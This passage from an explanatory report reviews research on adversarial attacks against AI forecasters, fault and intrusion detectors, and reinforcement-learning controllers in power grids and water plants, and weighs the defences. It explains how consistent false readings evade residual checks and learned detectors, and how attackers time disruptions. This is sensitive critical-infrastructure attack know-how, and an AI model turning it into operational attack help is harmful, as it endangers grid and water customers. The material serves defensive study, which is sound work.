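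The check tests only whether the plan works exactly as written. A crew that ran into trouble could connect fewer customers at a time, which would turn the failure into a delay, but the delay would still add to the resilience loss. Chao and colleagues suggest having the fixed-output sources carry more of the early load, so that the balancing sources keep some spare capacity for unexpected changes.

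### Solar, wind and price forecasts

Conventional power stations have to supply whatever demand is left after solar and wind, so an attacker can create a 1,000 MW shortage by making a wind forecast too high by that amount. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) reviews several studies of such attacks. One found high costs and possible grid instability, and another found that wind forecasts were easiest to distort when winds were high. A likely reason is that the power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so until a turbine reaches full output, a 10% higher speed means about 33% more power.

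Their own experiment concerns factories that save money by shifting production to hours when electricity is cheap. They trained a network on German market data to predict the next day's prices from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output. The attacker, who knew the network's parameters, altered these inputs so that the network would predict high prices for cheap hours and low prices for expensive ones.

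When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, the factories kept about 90% of their savings from being flexible. The direction of the changes mattered more than their size. A schedule depends mostly on which hours are cheapest, so an error that raises every price equally does little harm, while a smaller error that reverses the price order of two hours can be expensive.

This result is reassuring for a factory's finances, but it doesn't measure the effect on the grid. If many factories received the same false prices, they could all move production into the evening peak and worsen a shortage.

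### General-purpose forecasting models

The forecasting models in the Swiss study were trained on one country's data. Companies now also offer general-purpose models, trained on many kinds of time series, that can forecast series that were not in their training data. A utility that uses one does not have to train its own model, but an attacker is also more likely to be able to get a copy, because many of these models are public.

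*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) tests attacks on six time-series foundation models, using eight data sets that include electricity demand and solar output. The attacker altered past values of the series being forecast, not a weather feed, so in practice this attack would require access to meters or their data. The table shows how much the forecast error grew when the attacker could only query the model and see its forecasts.

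| Model | Electricity | Solar |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 145% | 303% |
| TabPFN-TS | 53% | 164% |
| TimeMoE | 37% | 143% |
| Moirai | 6% | 72% |
| Chronos | 5% | 63% |
| UniTS | 0% | 6% |

An attacker with full knowledge of the model could raise TimesFM's error by about 27 times its normal value on electricity data and 49 times on solar data. UniTS was fairly stable under the same conditions, with error increases of 18% and 34%. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because UniTS was trained on several different tasks.

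These figures average over attacks of different strengths, including some that changed every past value by a large amount, so they overstate the effect of a hidden attack. They also measure error relative to each model's normal error, so an accurate model can score badly because its normal error is small. The ranking is still useful to a buyer because the differences between models are large.

Some changes that improved accuracy also made models more vulnerable to attack. Giving a model 512 past values instead of 128 improved its normal forecasts but made its error more than seven times as large when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. Larger models were also generally easier to attack with full knowledge, though size made no consistent difference when the attacker could only send queries. Forecasts were usually most sensitive to the latest input values, so an operator with limited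 time should check those first.

### AI weather models

An attacker who targets a weather model doesn't have to intercept a utility's feed, because the weather service itself sends out the false temperature. Grid operators, airlines, flood engineers and emergency planners may all use the same forecast, so they would all be wrong in the same direction on the same day. Electricity imports would also offer less protection, since neighbouring grids would underestimate their demand too.

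*Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (2025) describes AI weather models as comparable to established forecasting systems and sometimes better, so false inputs to them matter. Random noise in the starting conditions barely affects the average forecast of FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI weather models. But Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, calculated changes that made its forecast for the next day resemble weather they had chosen. They could do this by altering only temperature, or only the data over South America. Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, developed another attack that targets particular places, and *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) extends the idea to the predicted tracks of tropical cyclones.

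The most detailed test was on GenCast, a Google model that produces many possible forecasts from random starting points. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tried to make it forecast false extreme weather two days ahead at 100 populated places. They limited their changes to the input to 0.25% of the usual error in the estimate of current weather, which they considered less than one satellite's influence. Where that estimate is normally off by 1°C, the limit is 0.0025°C.

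At this limit they could raise forecast wind speed by an average of 30.7 metres per second, temperature by 24.6°C and rainfall by 221 millimetres in 12 hours. Less than a third of the limit was typically enough to push a wind or rain forecast into the range of extreme weather. They could also hide real events. In a replay of Hurricane Katrina, the altered forecast no longer showed the storm coming ashore near New Orleans.

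An attacker targeting electricity would need a much smaller error than this. A forecast 25°C too warm would make meteorologists suspicious, but one 2°C too warm is an ordinary mistake. A 2°C error might move a demand forecast less than the Swiss study suggests, however, because the attacker in that study could choose the most harmful direction for each temperature separately. A weather model's errors are smoother, with neighbouring cities and hours mostly wrong in the same direction.

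Carrying out the attack would be much harder than simulating it. Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished global grid of current weather, whereas a hacker inside a satellite system could change only that satellite's readings. Meteorologists combine those with readings from many other sources before they reach the model, and changes of a few thousandths of a degree might be lost in the process. Forecasts are also updated continually, so the attacker would have to keep altering the data until somebody acted on a false forecast.

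The attack also requires the model's parameters, which many developers publish. If they stopped, an attacker would have to learn from the forecasts alone, and 1,000 queries to a system that runs every 12 hours would take about 500 days. But AI may take over the step that combines the readings, which would let an attacker calculate the most harmful change to each raw reading directly. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* notes that AI weather models often become unstable when they take in real observations, so this step was still a problem as of December 2025.

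In 2014 hackers broke into NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, and briefly interrupted its satellite images, according to Arif and colleagues. Staff notice such a loss of data at once, and the incident doesn't show that anyone could alter the data undetected.

### Defences tested on forecasters

Looking for suspicious values in the weather data probably won't work well against a careful attacker. Imgrund and colleagues assumed, unrealistically, that the defender knows exactly how noisy the data should be, and their statistical test still caught only about 3% of the false wind and temperature forecasts and 0.2% of those for rain. They also considered checking extreme forecasts against a conventional physics-based model. This could expose an invented storm, but if an attacker hides a real one, there is no extreme forecast to prompt the check. Running both models all the time would avoid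 this problem, but staff would still have to decide which to believe when the forecasts differ, and the AI model is often the better one.

A utility can protect its own feed more easily by buying weather data from suppliers that use different models. With two feeds, one of them false, averaging the temperatures would roughly halve the error in the earlier example. The forecast would be about 8,500 MW, the operator would have 8,755 MW ready, and the shortage would shrink from 760 MW to 245 MW. With three feeds, the operator can take the middle value each time, so one false feed can't push the temperature outside the range of the other two. Taking the middle value doesn't help if all three suppliers resell the same forecast.

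Developers can also make the model itself more resistant to false inputs through adversarial training, which adds altered inputs, paired with the correct outputs, to the training data. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies of solar and wind forecasts in which this made the model more robust but less accurate. A grid operator would have less accurate forecasts every day in exchange for protection that helps only during an attack.

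In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) screen a forecaster's inputs without changing the forecaster itself. Their detector checks a customer's recent electricity use for signs of tampering. If it finds any, a second program smooths out the suspicious fluctuations, using a similar stretch of that customer's past data as a guide. If no past stretch is similar enough, the system makes a simple forecast that carries recent demand forward.

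The detector was tested against two attacks on three data sets. Its score combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The best version scored between 0.92 and 1, while some others fell to about 0.78. The detector built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecaster, never scored above 0.32.

The best method tested for combining the detector's evidence caught 96% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 2.2% of clean inputs. Real attacks would be far rarer than in the test. If one input in 1,000 were false, only about 4% of the detector's alarms would be correct, so the repair needs to do little damage to clean data. The check for a good match reduced, from 5.4% to 2.1%, the share of repairs that made the forecast noticeably worse, and the repairs still removed about 62% of the error in the altered data.

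The repairs worked much worse during rare events. They removed only 29% of the error, made the forecast worse in nearly 10% of cases, and were possible for only 55% of the inputs the detector had rejected. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of similar past data. An operator would have the same problem during a record heat wave, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

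## Deceiving the models that watch for faults and intrusions

A power grid's control room receives thousands of readings, some of them wrong because a meter has drifted or a message has gone missing. Its software uses these readings to calculate the grid's most probable condition, a process called state estimation, and then compares the readings with the result. This comparison catches broken meters well but can miss false readings that an attacker has made consistent with one another. Researchers have trained detectors to look for those too, so an attacker has to deceive both the comparison and the detectors.

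### The residual check

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, set out the standard calculation. The measurements z, such as power flows and voltages, depend on the state s, which consists of the size and timing of the voltage at every junction:

z = h(s) + e,

where h stands for the laws of power flow and e for measurement noise. The software finds the state ŝ that fits the measurements best, giving accurate meters more weight. It then calculates the residual,

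r = ‖z − h(ŝ)‖,

which is the overall gap between the actual measurements and those the estimated state would produce. If r exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm.

In a simple example, one line brings 120 megawatts (MW) into a junction with no customers of its own, and two lines, B and C, carry away 80 MW and 40 MW. Line B can safely carry only 70 MW, so it is overloaded. To hide this, an attacker changes B's reading to 60 MW, but the readings then show 20 MW more entering the junction than leaving it. If the three meters are equally accurate, the best fit moves each value by 6.7 MW, and the residual is 6.7 × √3, or about 11.5. This exceeds a threshold of 5, so the alarm goes off. But if the attacker also changes the incoming reading to 100 MW, the readings balance (100 = 60 + 40), the residual is zero, and operators see line B running 10 MW below its limit.

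The same method works on a whole grid. In a simplified linear model, h(s) is a matrix H times the state s. To shift the estimated state by an amount c, the attacker adds a = Hc to the measurements. Since z + a = H(s + c) + e, the false readings fit the false state exactly as well as the true readings fit the true state, so the residual doesn't change.

The attacker must know H, which depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties, and must control every meter whose reading has to change. In the example, the incoming line probably has another meter at its far end, which would also need a false reading. Operators can exploit the second requirement by protecting a well-chosen set of meters with encryption or tamper-proof hardware, but Chen and colleagues note that these upgrades are expensive.

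Adding a learned detector is cheaper. It might, for example, flag a reading that shows line B carrying unusually little power for a hot weekday afternoon, even though the readings add up. But its protection depends on the data it was trained on. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) tested three methods that use deep learning to generate false readings. The residual check caught 1% to 5% of these attacks, no better than its false-alarm rate of about 4.5% on genuine readings. Learned detectors trained on older, textbook attacks detected those almost perfectly, but one of them, a neural network, detected none of the new ones.

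### Passing two checks at once

The first researchers to attack these detectors borrowed methods from image recognition. A common one changes every input slightly in whichever direction pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), a task-force report for the electrical engineers' association IEEE, compares the method's effect on pictures and on grid readings. Larger changes soon fool an image classifier while the picture still looks almost the same. When the method is used on grid readings, the success rate stays low as the changes grow, but the residual climbs steadily and crosses the alarm threshold before the attack works often enough to be useful.

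An attacker can darken one pixel in an image without changing its neighbours, but changing one power flow reading contradicts the readings around it because physical laws relate them.

This protects a grid only from attackers who ignore the physics. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (2021) describes a search that corrects the false readings at every step so that they still satisfy the grid equations. Chen and colleagues achieve the same effect by searching over false states instead of false readings. They look for the smallest change that makes the detector output "normal".

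The disguise has a drawback for the attacker because it alters the false data they wanted to inject. Engineers measure the alteration with the change of attack intensity, which is the size of the false data after the disguise divided by its size before. According to Zografopoulos and colleagues, attacks that evade detection more often generally have a lower ratio. Chen and colleagues also found that the ratio fell as the original attack grew.

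In the junction example, suppose the attacker has to shrink both changes from 20 MW to 12 MW, a ratio of 0.6, to evade the detector. Line B then appears to carry 68 MW, which still hides the overload. At a ratio of 0.4, the changes are 8 MW, line B appears to carry 72 MW, and the control room can see the overload. A detector that an attacker can evade is still useful because it limits how far the attacker can falsify the readings.

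However, attackers' methods are improving. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) presents an attack that learns the physical relationships from past measurements, so the attacker needs only limited knowledge of the grid. In tests against ten learned detectors and the residual check, it scored 18.69% on a measure that combines stealth with impact, compared with 5.61% for the best competing attack.

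### An attacker with a local view

Chen and colleagues mostly assume that the attacker knows the detector completely, which is a worst case. In *HKD-ACPA*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker knows much less. Their attacker damages several power lines in one part of a grid, blocks the measurements from that area, and alters a few readings from the junctions around it. The aim is to mislead the learned detector that the control room uses to identify the damaged lines from the remaining data.

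The attacker knows the layout of the local area, can read local measurements, and has intercepted some of the detector's past outputs. The attacker uses this information to train a substitute model, plus a second model that corrects for differences between the attacker's data and the control room's. The attacker then uses reinforcement learning to choose which readings to change, and a separate calculation to set the size of each change. In the main test, the attacker could change at most nine readings, each by no more than 25%, and never queried the real detector.

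Ren and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated attacks on each of two standard test grids.

| | 30-junction grid | 118-junction grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the attacked area | 8 | 24 |
| Damaged lines missed, before and after false data | 29.8%, 44.3% | 25.3%, 33.3% |
| Intact lines wrongly flagged, before and after | 5.2%, 49.6% | 30.0%, 42.0% |
| Attacks that newly hid at least one line | 74.0% | 46.3% |
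| The same, with random changes to readings | 24.4% | 25.3% |

The success rates in the last two rows count only the cases in which the detector had found every damaged line before the attack. There were 258 of these on the smaller grid and 408 on the larger one, so the detector was already making mistakes in most cases. Random changes also hid a line about a quarter of the time. The attack's success rate was higher than that of random changes by about 50 percentage points on the smaller grid and 21 on the larger.

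When the attacker was limited to three readings instead of nine, the detector's accuracy score still fell about 85% as much on the smaller grid and about half as much on the larger one.

The study's rules limit how many readings the attacker changes and by how much, but don't require the false readings to pass a residual check. Ren and colleagues suggest power-flow consistency checks as a countermeasure, and the attack may be much less effective in a control room that already runs them. The attack also requires physical damage to power lines and a data blackout in the same area, so staff would know roughly where to look even if the detector couldn't tell them which lines to repair.

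### Hiding a manipulated water system

Water systems have physical constraints too. *ConAML* (2020) examined SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant that researchers in Singapore use for experiments, and found that its flow meters' readings limit one another, so an attacker can't choose each one freely. SWaT has six treatment stages and 51 sensors and actuators, according to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), and produces about five gallons (19 litres) of water a minute.

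Engineers can also train a detector on readings from normal operation instead of writing down all such relationships. One popular type, the autoencoder, compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the originals from them. It reconstructs familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. This works much like the residual check, but with learned relationships in place of known equations.

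*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attempts to hide manipulations from such a detector, using data from a simulated water network and from WADI, a physical testbed for water distribution. In the WADI data, the detector flagged 68% of the moments when an unconcealed attack was under way. An attacker who knew the detector's internals cut this to 12% by falsifying 4 of 82 sensor readings. An attacker who knew only that the detector used deep learning, and who controlled only the sensors attached to one local controller, cut it to 36%.

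In a replay attack, the attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back during the manipulation. This old technique worked less well than expected. Replaying the readings of every sensor in the simulated network hid the attack completely, but replaying only some of them usually set off more alarms than making no attempt to hide the attack, because the recorded readings from one tank didn't match the current readings from the next.

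Erba and colleagues also tried their methods live on WADI. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when nobody concealed them, and none when the researchers simulated false sensor readings. Calculating each set of false readings took about five milliseconds with the faster method. In this test, though, the attacker could falsify every sensor's readings, which would be very hard in a waterworks spread across a city.

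Some detectors fail against simpler attacks. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) tested four industrial anomaly detectors against false sensor readings that an attacker could create without knowing how the industrial process works. Three detectors missed most of these attacks. Freezing a sensor's reading at a constant value sometimes evaded detection. The detectors were vulnerable unless they checked both how each reading changes over time and how it relates to the others.

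Newer detectors haven't solved the problem. The one in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scored 0.832 out of 1 for detection on SWaT but only 0.615 on WADI, which was still the best of the methods compared. Three of the 15 attack periods in the WADI data involve changes smaller than the normal variation in the readings. An attacker who stays within that range may not need to deceive the model, although such small changes should do less damage.

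### Causing false alarms on purpose

An attacker can also make a detector report problems that don't exist. This takes much less skill, because the attacker doesn't need to know the grid's layout or the detector's design. In the junction example, hiding the overload required two consistent changes, but changing any one reading by 20 MW set off the alarm.

The study by Ren and colleagues suggests that false data could make a detector much less useful. If two of the eight lines in the attacked part of the smaller grid were damaged, the average rates in the table imply that the detector would normally flag 1.4 damaged lines and 0.3 intact ones, so most of its warnings would be correct. With the false data, it would flag 1.1 damaged lines and 3.0 intact ones. Nearly three-quarters of its warnings would then be wrong, and repair crews could waste hours inspecting undamaged equipment.

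False alarms were also easier to produce than missed faults on the larger grid. One of the simpler methods in the comparison, which used the same kind of substitute model, raised the share of intact lines wrongly flagged from 30% to 61%. But it also helped the detector find damaged lines, cutting the share missed from 25% to 12%. Such an attack doesn't hide damage, but it could keep staff busy.

An attacker can also use a flood of false alarms to prepare for a hidden attack. If staff raise the alarm threshold to reduce the number of alarms, the detector will miss larger manipulations than before. However, a flood is easy to notice, and staff who suspect a faulty detector may switch to other sources of information, but they have no reason to do so when the detector misses a fault.

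### What late detection costs

Deceiving a detector harms the service only when the detector fails to report a real fault or manipulation, which then lasts longer.

In the earlier example of a 1.6-hour resilience loss, service fell to 60% before it began to recover. If deception delays detection by one hour, service stays at 60% for an hour longer, which raises the loss by 0.4 hours to 2.0 hours. The added loss equals the fraction of service lost multiplied by the length of the delay, so an hour's delay in a complete blackout would add a full hour.

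This assumes that the recovery takes no longer than before, which may be too optimistic. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes an experiment on SWaT in which attackers held a tank's level reading at 700 millimetres and kept the outflow pump running for 20 minutes. The plant took a long time to return to its normal cycle after the attack stopped. A drained tank has to refill, and it loses more water the longer the pump runs unnoticed. If the extra hour in the example also lengthened the recovery by an hour, the total loss would rise to 2.2 hours.

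The delay will often be shorter than an hour, because the learned detector is rarely the only source of information. Customers report losing power or water, and crews can see a broken line. Deception matters more for problems that build up before anyone loses service, such as the hidden overload on line B.

### Defences that change

Chen and colleagues compared how well several defences handled attacks that a learned detector and the residual check would both miss. Four strengthened a single detector, for instance through adversarial training. Others used a pool of ten slightly different detectors that decide by majority vote, since false data that fools one may not fool the rest.

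They also tried changing the grid itself. Some grids have devices that adjust a line's reactance, which affects how much power flows along it. If an adjustment changes the split between two parallel lines from equal to 60/40, an attacker who still reports equal flows will fail the residual check. The table gives the results for a simulated grid with 14 junctions.

| Defence | Disguised attacks caught | Increase in operating cost |
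|---|---|---|
| Four ways of strengthening one detector | 0% | None |
| Pool of ten detectors | 94.2% | None |
| Small line changes alone | 9% | 0.1% |
| Large line changes alone | Over 99% | 1.6% |
| Pool of ten with small line changes | Over 99% | 0.1% |

The combination is appealing because the small line changes add little cost and the pool provides most of the remaining protection. Preparing it took about 26 minutes of computing, which fits the suggested schedule of changing the lines every few hours.

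But the comparison isn't entirely even, because the attackers who defeated the four strengthened detectors knew the current settings, while those who faced the pool had built their attacks against an earlier model. The results therefore show that it helps to make an attacker's knowledge out of date, but not that a pool would withstand someone who had learned its current settings. The tests also used simulated measurements, and the method doesn't identify which meters are sending false data.

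Another approach looks for readings that fit the grid equations too well. Genuine measurements contain noise, so they never fit perfectly, whereas readings generated by deep learning can lack some of that noise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* tests a two-sided check, which can also raise an alarm when the residual (the mismatch between the readings and the equations) is unusually small. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) similarly attributes the weakness of the usual check to its decision rule, not to the residual itself. On four test grids, a new rule trained on one layout kept an average score above 0.98 when the layout changed. In comparisons on the 14-junction grid, detectors that used the raw measurements failed to adapt.

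A two-sided check wouldn't catch the textbook attack, which adds Hc to genuine readings and leaves their noise intact. Operators would still need a detector trained on that attack. An attacker who knows about the two-sided check could also try to add realistic noise.

Including more related sensors may be the easiest way to improve industrial detectors. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) studied attackers who feed a detector slightly abnormal data while it retrains, so that it gradually learns to classify a manipulation as normal. On SWaT, adding two related sensors to the model completely blocked three such attacks.

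### What explanations reveal

Staff are more likely to trust an alarm if they can see what caused it, so developers add explanation tools that show which inputs most influenced a model's output. An attacker can use these explanations as a rough list of the model's sensitivities, which a black-box attacker would otherwise have to estimate with hundreds of queries.

In the dissertation *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology), Sánchez Collado (2026) tested whether explanations of a model's decisions help attackers. The tests covered several kinds of model, including detectors that look for intrusions in the network traffic of electrical substations. Changes to the data that were guided by explanations evaded detection substantially more often than unguided changes and needed to alter less of it. Explanations also made it easier to corrupt training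 data and to copy a model by querying it.

The risk could grow as regulation spreads. The EU's AI Act requires transparency from high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and Sánchez Collado points out that explanations may then reach outside auditors and contractors. Restricting who sees the explanations would help. Ren and colleagues suggest encrypting a detector's confidence scores or reporting them less precisely, which would also help. However, an attacker who can query the model, or who has built a good substitute, can still run explanation tools independently.

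Sánchez Collado found that a changing defence made an intrusion detector considerably more robust with little overhead. The defence spread the detector's reliance across more inputs, so no small set of them decides the result, and an explanation is less useful to an attacker. Sánchez Collado doesn't recommend giving up explanations.

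## Misleading AI controllers

A misled controller can create a new fault because its output changes how the equipment runs, whereas a misled detector leaves an existing fault in place. Most of the research concerns controllers trained by reinforcement learning, and most of it uses simulated power grids.

### How a controller reads the grid

At each step, the controller receives a list of numbers describing the grid's state: how much power each line carries, how much each junction produces or consumes, and which lines are in service. A neural network called the policy turns this list into an action, such as changing a power station's output or rearranging the connections inside a substation, which alters the path the power takes. In Grid2Op, the simulator behind most of these studies, a step usually represents five minutes.

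The simulator then calculates the new state and gives the controller a reward. In the version that Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, describe, the reward grows as the grid wastes less energy and adjusts its generators less, and it drops to zero in a blackout. Training adjusts the policy π to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

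J = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], with aₜ = π(sₜ),

where sₜ, aₜ and rₜ are the state, action and reward at step t, and T is the number of steps.

An attacker who adds a false amount δ to the readings makes the controller choose π(s + δ), while the power still flows according to the true state s. In the earlier junction example, line B carries 80 MW, 10 MW above its safe limit, but false readings put it at 60 MW. With the true figure, the controller would move power off line B. Because the false figure shows 10 MW of spare capacity, it might instead move 8 MW onto B from line C to reduce losses. B would then carry 88 MW, about a quarter more than its limit, rather than the 68 MW the controller predicted.

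Each action also affects the grid's next state, so one bad decision can worsen conditions for all later ones. But if the attack stops, the controller gets a correct reading within five minutes and may undo the error.

### An attacker that learns when to strike

The EU's AI Act requires safeguards against inputs designed to make a high-risk AI system fail, but checking whether a controller meets this requirement is hard without a way to measure the damage such inputs cause. Timothy Tjhay, Ricardo Bessa and José Paulos of INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, proposed a set of metrics in their 2025 paper *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* and tried them on a controller that keeps power flows within the lines' limits.

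The experiments consisted of 35 episodes on a simulated grid with 14 junctions, the IEEE 14-bus system. The controller's readings were disturbed in three ways. The first was random error. The second was a gradient-based attacker, which calculates the small change to the readings that would most disturb the controller's choice. The third was an attacker that had learned by trial and error when to strike. Both attackers could change the readings by at most 10%.

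The controller's reward and survival (how long it kept the grid running) mostly stayed above 90% of normal under random errors and the gradient-based attacker. Its reward, survival and reward per action all fell below 30% under the learned attacker.

Timing probably explains much of the difference. On a quiet night, a grid has spare capacity on most lines, and a wrong action does little harm. The same action during the evening peak may overload a line. An attacker trained against the controller can learn to recognise such moments, whereas one that only looks for the most misleading change at each step is not designed to target them.

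The fall in reward per action means that the controller earned less while it was running or had to act more often for the same reward. The fall in total reward doesn't show this, because total reward would drop even if the controller performed perfectly until a sudden blackout cut the run short.

Three more measures describe how performance changes over time. Degradation time is how long performance keeps getting worse after a disturbance starts to affect it, and recovery time is how long it then takes to return towards normal. The third measure is the area between the reward curves of an undisturbed run and a disturbed run, which resembles the resilience loss but uses reward instead of service.

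Under the learned attacker, the grid's state took an average of 1,057 steps, or about 88 hours, to return towards normal. Customers would not necessarily have lost power during that time, because a grid can supply everyone while its lines are connected in an unusual and less secure way. The simulated controller worked alone, and staff in a real control room would probably have stepped in much sooner.

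These measures can make a complete failure look mild. Suppose a controller normally earns 100 points a step for 1,000 steps. In one disturbed run, the reward falls to 80 for 500 steps and then recovers, so the area between the curves is 20 × 500 = 10,000. In a second run, the reward falls to 40 and the grid blacks out after 100 steps. If the comparison stops at the blackout, the area is 60 × 100 = 6,000, and the blackout appears less damaging than the run that recovered. Counting the missing 900 steps as zero reward would raise the second run's area to 96,000.

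Early failure similarly distorts the times. A run that ends after 100 steps can't have a degradation time longer than 100 steps, and has no recovery time. An average of only the runs that recovered would leave out the worst ones. Buyers who compare controllers on these measures should therefore look at survival first.

### Cutting power lines

Pan and colleagues tested some of the strongest grid controllers of their time, including two winners of the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. Their attacker disconnected power lines but didn't falsify any readings, so the controllers received accurate information about which lines were out. This tests whether a controller can cope with real disruptions, including storms and equipment faults, but not whether someone can mislead it.

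The attacker could act at most once every 50 steps and target only about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. They trained the attacker by rewarding it for reducing the controller's reward. The table shows the average number of steps each controller survived, out of a maximum of 864 (three days).

| Controller and grid | No attack | Random line cuts | Learned attacker |
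|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 junctions | 813 | 343 | 160 |
| KAIST, larger grid | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL, larger grid | 864 | 104 | 7 |

Each row is for a different grid, so the controllers aren't directly comparable. But in every row, the learned attacker did much more damage than random cuts, and in most runs it caused a blackout with a single cut. These controllers therefore weren't keeping the margin that the N-1 rule requires of human operators. Training rewarded them for running the grid cheaply and avoiding blackouts, but it included fewer such emergencies.

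Keeping the controller secret wouldn't have helped much. In another test, the attacker trained against KAIST and then attacked two other controllers. NANYANG, a third-place competitor, survived 98 steps instead of 451, and a simple baseline controller survived 27 instead of 128. Pan and colleagues think the attacker had learned which lines were critical to the grid, which would be useful against any controller.

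The test also suggests that competition results are a poor guide to security. Without an attack, KAIST lasted 790 steps and NANYANG 451. When both faced the same attacker, KAIST lasted 118 steps and NANYANG 186, even though the attacker had been trained against NANYANG.

The larger grids had 36 substations and 59 lines. Pan and colleagues considered them realistic enough to expect similar results on a real grid, but a national grid is far bigger and has staff and protective equipment that the simulation lacked. Four years later, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that controllers still struggled against adversaries and that the simulator's test grids still differed significantly from real ones.

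Many later studies routinely include an opponent, but it may be weak. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the opponent disconnects a line picked at random from a fixed list and must wait before attacking again, and the line reconnects automatically. A controller that passes this test has shown that it can handle random line outages, but the 2021 results suggest that it could still fail quickly against an attacker who chooses which line to disconnect.

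### A battery that charges at the wrong time

Controllers can also manage demand. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tests attacks on simulated controllers that decide when to charge and discharge the battery of a single residential building. The controllers' readings, such as weather, prices and household demand, came from real Californian data, and the attacker altered them. In most of the tests, the attacker knew the controller's parameters.

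The first attacks changed about 99% of one controller's actions but did little harm. With the AI controller, the building used 88% as much electricity as it would have without one, and the attacks raised this to between 91% and 93%. Most of the changes to the controller's actions were small, such as charging the battery a little faster than was ideal.

The researchers then trained a second network to choose the worst possible action at each moment, and altered the controller's readings until it took that action. Electricity use rose to 327% of the level without a controller, and the daily peak to 293%. But the attack required changing temperature readings by several degrees every hour, which staff could easily notice.

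Their new method is a compromise in which the attacker tries only to turn charging into discharging or the reverse, rather than to force one particular action. The table compares it with an ordinary attack that made equally small changes. It covers two controllers, one that can choose any charging rate and one that has to choose from 20 fixed levels. Electricity use is relative to the same building without an AI controller.

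| | Any charging rate | 20 fixed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reversed, ordinary attack | 27% | 4.2% |
| Decisions reversed, new attack | 95.7% | 26.1% |
| Electricity use, ordinary attack | 102% | 89% |
| Electricity use, new attack | 124% | 96% |

Fixed levels made the controller much harder to mislead. The controller with fixed levels still resisted better when Broda-Milian and colleagues trained both types with the same method, so the training method alone doesn't explain the difference. This controller also performed almost as well as the best alternative in normal conditions.

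The researchers reduced the changes further, until a statistical test could not distinguish the false readings, as a group, from the true ones. The attack then raised electricity use by 8.5 percentage points for the controller in the table that can choose any rate, and by 2.5 points for the one with fixed levels. However, the false readings varied more from hour to hour than real weather and demand do, and a test of these hourly changes distinguished them from the true readings. That test compared a whole year of readings with the correct originals, which no real defender would have. A short attack could also end before a defender had collected enough data to recognise it.

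To affect a grid rather than just raise one household's electricity bill, an attacker would have to mislead many such controllers at once or one that manages a very large load, such as an industrial park.

### What adversarial training gained

The main defence in these studies is adversarial training, in which the controller practises in a simulator while an attacker interferes. Pan and colleagues first trained the KAIST controller normally, then continued its training against different attackers whose strategies stayed fixed. The table shows how many of the 864 steps the resulting controllers survived on the larger grid.

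| Attacker during training | No attack | Random cuts | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the learned attacker increased survival under attack from just under 4 hours to nearly 28. It also improved normal operation, with no blackouts in the test scenarios and a higher reward. Training against random cuts gave some protection against random cuts but none against the learned attacker.

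Even so, when attacked, the best controller lasted less than half of the three days. It had also trained against the kind of attacker it later faced. An attacker retrained against the improved controller might find new weaknesses, but Pan and colleagues left testing this for future work.

This gain in normal performance is unusual. Defended solar and wind forecasters became less accurate, and Broda-Milian and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the battery. Their defended controller lost less performance under every attack they compared, but it used so much more electricity in normal conditions that it sometimes consumed more than the undefended one even during an attack. They don't recommend this training for a home battery against attackers who know the controller's parameters, though they suggest it could make sense for a hydroelectric plant or a large storage site. The training was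 more useful against an attacker who had only observed the controller and built an imitation of it.

The results may differ because losing a line is a normal hazard on a grid, so practising for it also helps prepare a controller for ordinary operation. Training on false temperature readings, however, makes a battery controller rely less on information that is nearly always correct.

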